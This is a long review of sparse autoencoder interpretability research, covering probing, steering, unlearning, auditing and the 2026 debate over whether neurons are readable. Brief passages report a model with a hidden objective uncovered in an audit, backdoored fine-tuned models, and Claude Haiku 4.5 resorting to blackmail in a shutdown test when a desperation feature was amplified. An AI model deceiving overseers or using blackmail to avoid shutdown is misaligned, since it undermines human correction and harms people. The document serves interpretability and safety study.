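A dictionary of features could still be useful even if its account of a model is incomplete or slightly wrong. Researchers have tested this by comparing features with simpler methods, and the results depend mostly on what the user knows at the start. Features usually do worse than simpler methods when the user knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. They have done better when the user knows what to look for but has no examples that isolate it, although a very simple method later matched their best-known success of this kind. They seem most useful for finding things nobody has thought to look for, but few studies of this use include a fair comparison.

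### Detecting something you have labels for

Google DeepMind's experiment on harmful prompts covered one labelled concept, while Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets. Each dataset posed a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations on the last token of each text. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts. The baselines used the raw activations with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe), small neural networks and boosted decision trees.

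An SAE discards information, so the researchers expected probes trained on its features to do worse than simpler methods when clean data was plentiful. They hoped a short list of meaningful features would help under four harder conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples |
| Unbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% positive examples |
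| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped |
| Shifted data | Test texts of a different kind, such as translations, for 8 datasets |

A new method can easily win on a few of 113 datasets by luck, so the researchers tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. For each dataset, they selected the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on the test data, first with only the baselines and then with SAE probes added. Under ordinary conditions, they selected an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding SAE probes made no meaningful difference.

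Validation data are unreliable when the labels are noisy or the test texts are of a new kind, so in those cases the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better with noisy labels and often worse on new kinds of text. In one such failure, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 after translation into French, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase.

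Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had been more hopeful in an early forum post, written after a two-week project and first titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" On just over 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. With very noisy labels, they beat logistic regression on more than 60% of the datasets. But Kantamneni and Engels also noted that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when there was little data. Such wins are of little use unless people can tell in advance where they will occur, and the later toolkit test measured whether they could. The post now opens with a note withdrawing its conclusion.

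Another early advantage for SAE probes also shrank against a stronger baseline. In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset when each feature was represented by its highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Once the researchers trained an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to weight most, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. Anthropic's baseline had also used the whole text, but it took the highest value of each number in the activation separately, which works poorly because a single number seldom means much.

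They mainly advise putting as much effort into the baseline as into the new method. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer designs did not make significantly better probes. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, the company's account of using SAE features to find personal data in text, argues that published tests may undervalue SAEs because they mostly use clean labels and familiar data. That criticism doesn't fit the eight-design study well, since its SAE probes had no advantage with noisy labels or unfamiliar data either.

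### Steering towards a concept you can name

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering. It took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, and GPT-4o mini wrote the positive ones. The detection test included misleading texts that used a related word in a different sense.

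For steering, each method had to make Gemma work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2. An answer with a 0 on any of the three gets 0 overall, so a model that talks about nothing but the Golden Gate Bridge scores nothing if it ignores the question. These are the averages over the four layers:

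| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

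Even a classifier that only counts words, with an AUROC of 0.914, detected the concepts better than the labelled SAE features. But most of the SAE's shortfall came from bad labels. Choosing the feature with the training examples, rather than by its label, closed about 90% of the gap to the best method, so the dictionary usually contained a feature that tracked the concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels were partly responsible.

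However, better detection did not lead to better steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features. A direction can reliably indicate that a concept is present without causing the model to write about it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, defend SAEs by distinguishing features that mainly respond to the input from those that mainly affect what the model writes. In one of their examples, amplifying a feature that fires on "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. Amplifying a feature that promotes "hair" produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair. To find features of the second kind, they amplify a feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and check whether the words it should promote become more likely. This takes one run of the model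 per feature and no labelled data.

They reported that dropping the features that failed this check made SAE steering two to three times as good. Their figures give the check less credit than that:

| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, best features only | 0.546 | 0.470 |
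| LoRA in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Their scores were already well above AxBench's before they dropped any features, so much of the improvement came from other differences in how they ran the test. Choosing features multiplied the score by about 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. Choosing features also makes the comparison with LoRA too favourable to the features. Each AxBench concept belongs to one feature, so dropping a feature removes its concept from the average, while LoRA's score covers all 500 concepts.

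In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels instead. They matched features to the tags that users put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and kept the 50 best matches. For several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. This shows that some features steer well towards what their labels describe, but it is less helpful to someone who needs a particular concept, which may not be among the best matches. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking labels than for controlling a product.

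If SAEs with better labels also steered better, researchers could improve both by making SAEs more interpretable. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three models. They scored each SAE on how well its labels predicted when features fire and on AxBench steering. Across all pairs of SAEs, the one with the better labels also steered better about 65% of the time, a rank correlation of 0.30. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs.

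They then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering scores were on average 53% higher than with Arad and colleagues' method, but their correlation with label quality fell to about zero. Among the strongest steering features, a readable label is therefore a poor guide to which will work best. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features most closely correlated with a behaviour are not necessarily the best for steering it.

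Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner ran into the same problem. In the company's May 2026 Circuits Update, they describe two features that both fire on "green" and promote words for green. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature connected to later features for the colour codes used in web pages. When they asked about the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

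They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On their scale, 0 means the right feature always comes first, and random ranking would give 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance, when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, which is the usual basis for labelling a feature. It scored 0.355, a real improvement on a small test, when it also saw which words and later features each candidate promotes.

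### Removing dangerous knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, so that lucky guesses didn't count. This left 172 questions for the older model.

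Switching a feature off did not work. One feature fired on text about natural selection and mutation, including the correct answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave that answer a probability above 99%. It changed to a wrong answer only when the researchers set the feature to about −18, although features are never negative in normal use.

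For the newer model, the researchers chose SAE features that fired often on weapons-related biology and rarely on Wikipedia text, and set them to negative values whenever they fired. They compared this with RMU, which fine-tunes the model to disrupt its activations on dangerous text. Both methods removed similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method damaged answers about unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, though it appeared to do less damage to the prediction of ordinary web text. RMU also skewed the older model's answers toward option A, which it chose for 62% of questions, compared with 25% before.

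The researchers also checked whether the features' directions mattered. They kept the original features as triggers but made each one push the model in the direction of a random feature. This removed much less knowledge and did more damage in the newer model, but it worked just as well in the older one, so the method may have been detecting biology there and then disrupting the model in no particular way. In both models, the knowledge is still in the weights, and anyone who can switch off the SAE can get it back.

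Farrell and colleagues concluded that unlearning with SAEs would require much better SAEs or much better ways of using them. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to the intervention, which changes a feature wherever it fires, regardless of the rest of the text. The paper reports that unlearning can work if the intervention depends on context.

### Knowing the problem without having the labels

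Marks argued in the debate with Google DeepMind's team that interpretability should help most when people know what worries them but can't collect data that isolates it. His best evidence was SHIFT, a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender instead of profession. On a balanced test set, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time.

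To repair it, the researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answers and kept the 67 most important. They read the texts that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the job, such as features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They removed those 55 and retrained the classifier on the same biased data. They needed no biographies of male nurses or female professors. They had hoped to do the same with neurons but could interpret almost none of them.

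The following table includes results from a later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four groups, one of which is male nurses.

| Method | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
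| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| 10 word-level features removed (later post) | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Gendered words deleted from the data (later post) | 93.7% | 89.2% |

SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, but *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* got equally good results by deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and training an ordinary probe at an earlier layer. Most of SHIFT's benefit also came from 10 features at the start of the model, where activations reflect little more than the individual words. The task therefore doesn't show that SAEs find anything more abstract than words such as "she" and "her".

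Deleting words works only if you already suspect gender bias, whereas someone reading through the features might discover it. The experiment didn't test this advantage, because the researchers had set up the bias themselves. The post suggests harder tests for SHIFT, such as improving a probe for deception, where there may be no list of words to delete. It doesn't call SHIFT a bad method.

SAEs did better on a problem from a real company, Benchify, which used language models to write fuzz tests. These tests feed a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks. Benchify didn't want the tests to contain regular expressions (regexes), a compact notation for patterns in text, but the models kept writing them. The company had already tried rewording the prompt and having a second model rewrite the answers. Adam Karvonen and collaborators at Tilde Research used SAE features to detect when a model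 was about to write a regex and to steer it away. This worked better than steering with directions from probes that they had trained on their own datasets.

Marks, in *Sam Marks's Shortform*, thought this might be the first time anyone had used SAEs to solve a problem that came up in real work. He was surprised that steering could be more precise than a prompt. He thought this was because the instructions were so long that fixing the regex problem through the prompt made the model break some other rule. He also put the chance that the team had just been unlucky with its probe datasets at roughly 30%, and guessed that larger models would follow the instructions without help. A commenter asked why the company couldn't detect regexes in the output and generate those parts again. Marks agreed that the team should test this, unless it was impractical for Benchify. This is an important missing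 baseline, because regexes are fairly easy for a program to recognise.

### Finding a problem nobody has named

Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise, in which three of four teams uncovered a model's hidden objective, is much closer to a real safety problem than classifying headlines. But the successful teams combined SAEs with tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The team that failed had neither the training data nor access to the model's internals, so the exercise can't show which of the two made the difference. A clearer test would give several teams the same access and let only half of them use SAEs.

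Researchers can also look for unknown patterns in a collection of texts. Peng and colleagues give the example of studying which headlines people click on. The researcher finds the features that best predict clicks, reads their labels and turns them into hypotheses to test on new headlines. A linear probe can also predict clicks, but it mixes all the reasons together in one direction.

Kantamneni and colleagues found two flaws in datasets this way. One dataset contained texts labelled as written by a human or by ChatGPT, and a single feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. That feature fired mainly on full stops. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style.

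The other dataset was CoLA, a collection of sentences that people have marked as grammatical or not. A feature for bad grammar fired on sentences marked as correct, including "Our love their." The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the original label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the single feature matched the majority verdict more often than logistic regression did.

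The researchers later also used logistic regression to find both flaws. The SAE's remaining advantages were that it was convenient, because Neuronpedia already has labels for its features, and that it could show several separate patterns at once. These advantages could matter a lot to someone with only an afternoon to check a dataset, but the researchers didn't time the two methods.

Anthropic has also used features to audit models before release. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the safety testing report published with the model, Anthropic's researchers compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. But searching transcripts with features is still unwieldy, according to Anthropic's June 2026 Circuits Update. Even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words.

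In that update, Der, Kamath and Thompson trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. In one test chat, a model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature of the new one was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the new SAE's features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when given those features, it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary ones. The new features may therefore be good for deciding which conversations to read, with the ordinary ones still needed for detail.

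The method from Anthropic's May update for telling similar features apart also proved useful in an audit. The researchers had found several features related to desperation and wanted to know which could lead a model to misbehave. They used a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that someone is about to shut it down and that this person is having an affair. Haiku usually recognises the test and refuses to take part. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. Strengthening that feature made Haiku resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others did not. The method successfully predicted a serious behaviour, but the update reports no comparison with a simpler way of getting a direction for desperation, such as subtracting average activations.

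## Are learned features needed at all? The 2026 argument over neurons

Most of these studies compared SAE features with probes, prompts or fine-tuning. Few researchers compared the features with the model's own neurons, because most of the field thought neurons were unreadable. Anthropic wrote in 2022 that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to match clean concepts, and this belief was a main reason for training SAEs. In 2026, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic's fellows programme challenged this belief.

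### Tracing circuits through neurons

Arora and colleagues, who work at the research lab Transluce and at Stanford, argued that earlier studies had compared SAEs with the wrong "neuron" baseline, the output of an MLP layer. The layer first computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them to produce the output. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 2 and writes in the direction (0.5, −0.3, 0.4), it adds (1.0, −0.6, 0.8) to the output. A circuit built from output numbers would need all three to capture that one neuron. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations from before the mixing.

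Their main test was grammatical. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a verb that agrees with the subject of a sentence such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the nearest noun is misleading. They measured m, the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one. They used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons and 40 other pairs to test the circuit. In the test, they kept the neurons in the circuit and set all the others to their average activations:

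faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m(nothing) is the preference when every neuron is at its average. They also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and keeping everything else, which should give a score near 0. For example, suppose m is 4.0 for the whole model, 0 for nothing, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0.2 for everything else. The circuit then scores 0.95 on the first test and 0.05 on the second.

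Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. A better way of ranking neurons closed the remaining gap. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages the model's sensitivity at several points between two sentences, and it is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which holds the model's nonlinear steps fixed at their values on the prompt, much as attribution graphs do. Each neuron's score is then

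score = (change in its activation between the two sentences) × (effect on m per unit of activation)

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, roughly the same as the number of SAE features needed. The researchers tested the circuits in the original model, so they did not have to rely on a replacement model, and there was no reconstruction error.

Two caveats apply to the figure of 200 neurons. The sentences in each set follow a template, and a neuron's average activation over them preserves what they have in common, so the circuit only has to supply what differs, mainly whether the subject is singular or plural. There are also far more connections than neurons. When the team started from 1,000 neurons and pruned the connections between them, it needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

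Arora and colleagues then repeated Anthropic's Dallas experiment on the chat version of the model. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups that matched the ones Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

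The match is striking because both the model and the units were different. But the researchers set aside nine-tenths of the neurons their method had selected, and some of the remaining neurons fit their labels only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

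### A second look at the founding examples

In October, Cammarata made the broader claim that the field had misread the evidence for superposition from the start. He and Chris Olah had found some of that evidence in 2019, a circuit in the image model Inception v1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published one.

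He also reinterprets the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, he thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

Inception's last layer had seemed even worse, with almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames faults in the network's architecture, made worse by weak tools for looking at neurons. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular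 kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

This conflicts with Bricken and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that no change of architecture would give a language model fully clean neurons. The retraining weakens the most famous example that they and others had used, but it doesn't directly refute their conclusion, because Inception is an image model.

Cammarata attributes most of what still looks polysemantic to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns one thing during training and then extends to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

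The two explanations predict different groupings. Under superposition, a neuron might combine almost any concepts that rarely occur together, so we would learn little about the model from the combination. Under recursive generalization, each use should lead to the next. But people are good at finding links after the fact, and a V shape could connect many pairs of objects. The "iy" example is stronger because Cammarata could follow the neuron's growth during training. A stricter test would mix real groupings with random ones and check whether raters who don't know which is which find convincing links more often in the real ones.

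### What counts as one job

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% are not yet understood. He contrasts this with two results from 2023. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

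The difference between these figures is not a measure of progress, because the models, the tools and the standards had all changed. One change of standard is that Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron, its "poles", separately. A neuron in a modern language model multiplies two readings of its input, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A neuron that responds to law on one side and cooking on the other therefore counts as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles had one job and the poles were independent, both poles would pass in only 81% of neurons. Separating them makes sense because a negative activation pushes the model in the opposite direction, but it raises the headline number.

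The result also depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which his labelling tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. When he looked more closely at small samples of strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He treats all these numbers as a rough guide, and says he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

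The "John" neuron in Llama has one job or two, depending on the definition. It has two unrelated jobs if judged by when it fires, but only one, promoting "John", if judged by what it does. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap, who found this neuron, judge neurons by what they contribute to the output. By that standard, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A neuron could still do different jobs at different times, so this result doesn't confirm the figure of 90%.

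### The November measurements

Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly active neurons on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%.

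If weak activations hardly affect the model, a label that describes only the strong ones may be good enough. Someone had suggested this about SAE features in a reply to Joel Burget, and the result supports it for neurons on typical text. But the 2.9% rise is an average, so the rise could still be large on a few unusual tokens.

The Goodfire team also asked what each neuron does rather than what it responds to. It traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". For instance, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The team accepts that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

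AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the team tested in several ways:

| Test of the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
| Switch the neuron off, then replace its strong activations with ones guessed from the description | Repairs 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
| Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

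The first test is easy because it uses random text as the comparison. The second is much more demanding because the guessed activations replace the neuron's real ones inside the model. But it covers only strong activations, which are the ones that descriptions fit best.

Shone and Dunlap examined two further reasons for giving up on neurons. Researchers had thought that a model's way of representing a concept changes from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers had also pointed out that a fact seems to depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found this too, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact,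 so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

### Neurons put to use

A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons help with safety work. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so Shone and Dunlap could treat it as a ready-made steering direction that switches on in certain contexts. Without labelled examples, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automatic descriptions and the words they promote.

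The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as SAE features had in Google DeepMind's experiment. But neurons take less work to try than SAE features, because nobody has to train a dictionary first.

Neurons did better at steering, where they roughly matched trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, some of which had backdoors (behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off). Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This is straightforward because fine-tuning keeps the same set of neurons, whereas separately trained SAEs can divide the same activations differently.

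They also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and looking at the neurons helped show how.

### More neurons in larger models

Goodfire's figure of 320 neurons came from a single model. inneratom-ai ran the same kind of test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, they found how many neurons it has to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. These are the results for dense models, which use all of their neurons on every token:

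| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in all four families. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose steeply. Part of that rise may come from the standard used, because larger models usually start with a lower loss, and a limit of 2.9% of that loss is therefore stricter.

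Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when its shared expert is counted. This expert processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. Once inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12%, still well above 7.8%.

Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router. If the router sends an expert only tokens of a certain kind, that expert's neurons will look selective whatever they do. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

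None of this contradicts the claim that each neuron has one main job, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read a whole model. A person can't go through 286,000 active neurons for one token, however good their descriptions are. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used only 235 features on an average token. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and the transcoder's account was incomplete, but they suggest how much more people might have to read if they returned to neurons. The grammar experiment showed that the circuit for one behaviour is much smaller than the full set of active neurons. inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

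### Which texts the researchers used

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but objected that its results depend on the texts in the test. People want interpretability in order to anticipate what a model will do in situations nobody has seen, so a description that works on ordinary documents may fail exactly where it matters. The post suggests that a useful explanation should at least predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does.

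It lists harder material to try: patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, random gibberish, strange tokens that make models malfunction, jailbreaks, and the system prompts or constitutions that developers emphasise in training. The BERT neuron whose apparent meaning vanished on a second dataset is a precedent for this worry. Goodfire partly addresses it by writing new text to activate a neuron, which tests the neuron's description on examples from outside the corpus. But Goodfire bases the new text on the description, so this test can't reveal uses that the description leaves out. Jailbreaks would be the most informative addition, since safety teams already care about them and have large collections.

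### Reception and commercial interests

Some readers greeted Cammarata's essay as a major moment in scientific history. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports much less enthusiastic responses from others. Chris Potts called the essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression.

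Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right. Someone could know the main function of 90% of a model's neurons and still understand almost nothing about how they combine to produce a plan or a lie. Cammarata accepted that some people had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Potts's complaint was fair in October, when the evidence about language models was mostly preliminary audits. Measurements in the November paper address part of it.

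Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, so it benefits if customers believe that models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside checks, especially of the 90% figure, which depends heavily on judgement. It is less of a reason to doubt the general direction of the results, because Arora and colleagues had published theirs months earlier from other institutions, and Goodfire had itself built products on SAEs.

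### What remains of the case for SAEs

The 2026 work undermines the argument that researchers have to train a dictionary because there is no other way to read an MLP layer. It does not refute what researchers found with SAEs. Swapping Texas features for California ones changed Haiku's answer whether or not Haiku's neurons are readable. Finding a similar route from Dallas to Austin among Llama's neurons makes the original account more believable, if anything.

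The argument is weaker for other parts of a model. Neurons exist only in MLP layers, while many SAEs, including the one that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, describe the residual stream, which connects the layers. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to squeeze extra concepts into the residual stream but not into their neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and overlap everywhere would create too much interference. Correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method for splitting up a model's parameters, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If this view is right, someone could read an MLP layer directly and still need an SAE, or something like it, for the residual stream.

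Learned directions could also be useful inside an MLP layer without any superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that concepts can lie at right angles to one another without lining up with neurons. With two neurons, one concept might be (1, 1) and another (1, −1). Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though there are no more concepts than neurons, and the concepts can be told apart only by combining the neurons' activations. Goodfire's results suggest that many neurons are readable without such combinations, but they don't show that combinations add nothing.

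A direct comparison with neurons is therefore important. Arora and colleagues note that the largest transcoder study, Anthropic's methods paper on attribution graphs, compared its transcoder with neurons selected by how active they were, but did not run its tracing method on neurons in place of transcoder features. They want every new dictionary method to be compared with MLP neurons.

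## How expectations among researchers changed

Arora and colleagues' request for comparisons with neurons is typical of 2026, when researchers usually ask what a method adds over a simpler one. In 2023, they talked more about what solving superposition would make possible. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note dated 24 May 2023, presented Anthropic's work on superposition as a foundation and described research that might build on it. That October, Anthropic's team wrote that the next main obstacle was engineering rather than science.

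By the summer of 2024 much of the field had followed Anthropic in working on SAEs. Christopher Potts wrote on X on 5 August that this convergence seemed premature, because SAEs had no record of practical success that would justify neglecting other methods. He later said that people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing roughly from 23 May 2024, two days after *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, to 26 March 2025, when Google DeepMind made its announcement. He remembers junior researchers in those months who could not imagine any other approach.

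People who worked on SAEs had doubts too. Bushnaq (2024) complained in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* on LessWrong that inserting one of the best SAEs into a model usually made it predict text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq thought many people outside the field didn't realise this. Leo Gao and Neel Nanda, who were both building SAEs, largely agreed, though Nanda still guessed that SAEs could be useful.

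By 2025, leading figures in the field had split in their expectations. In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he was optimistic the field could succeed in time to matter. In September, the podcast host Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead".

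### Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks

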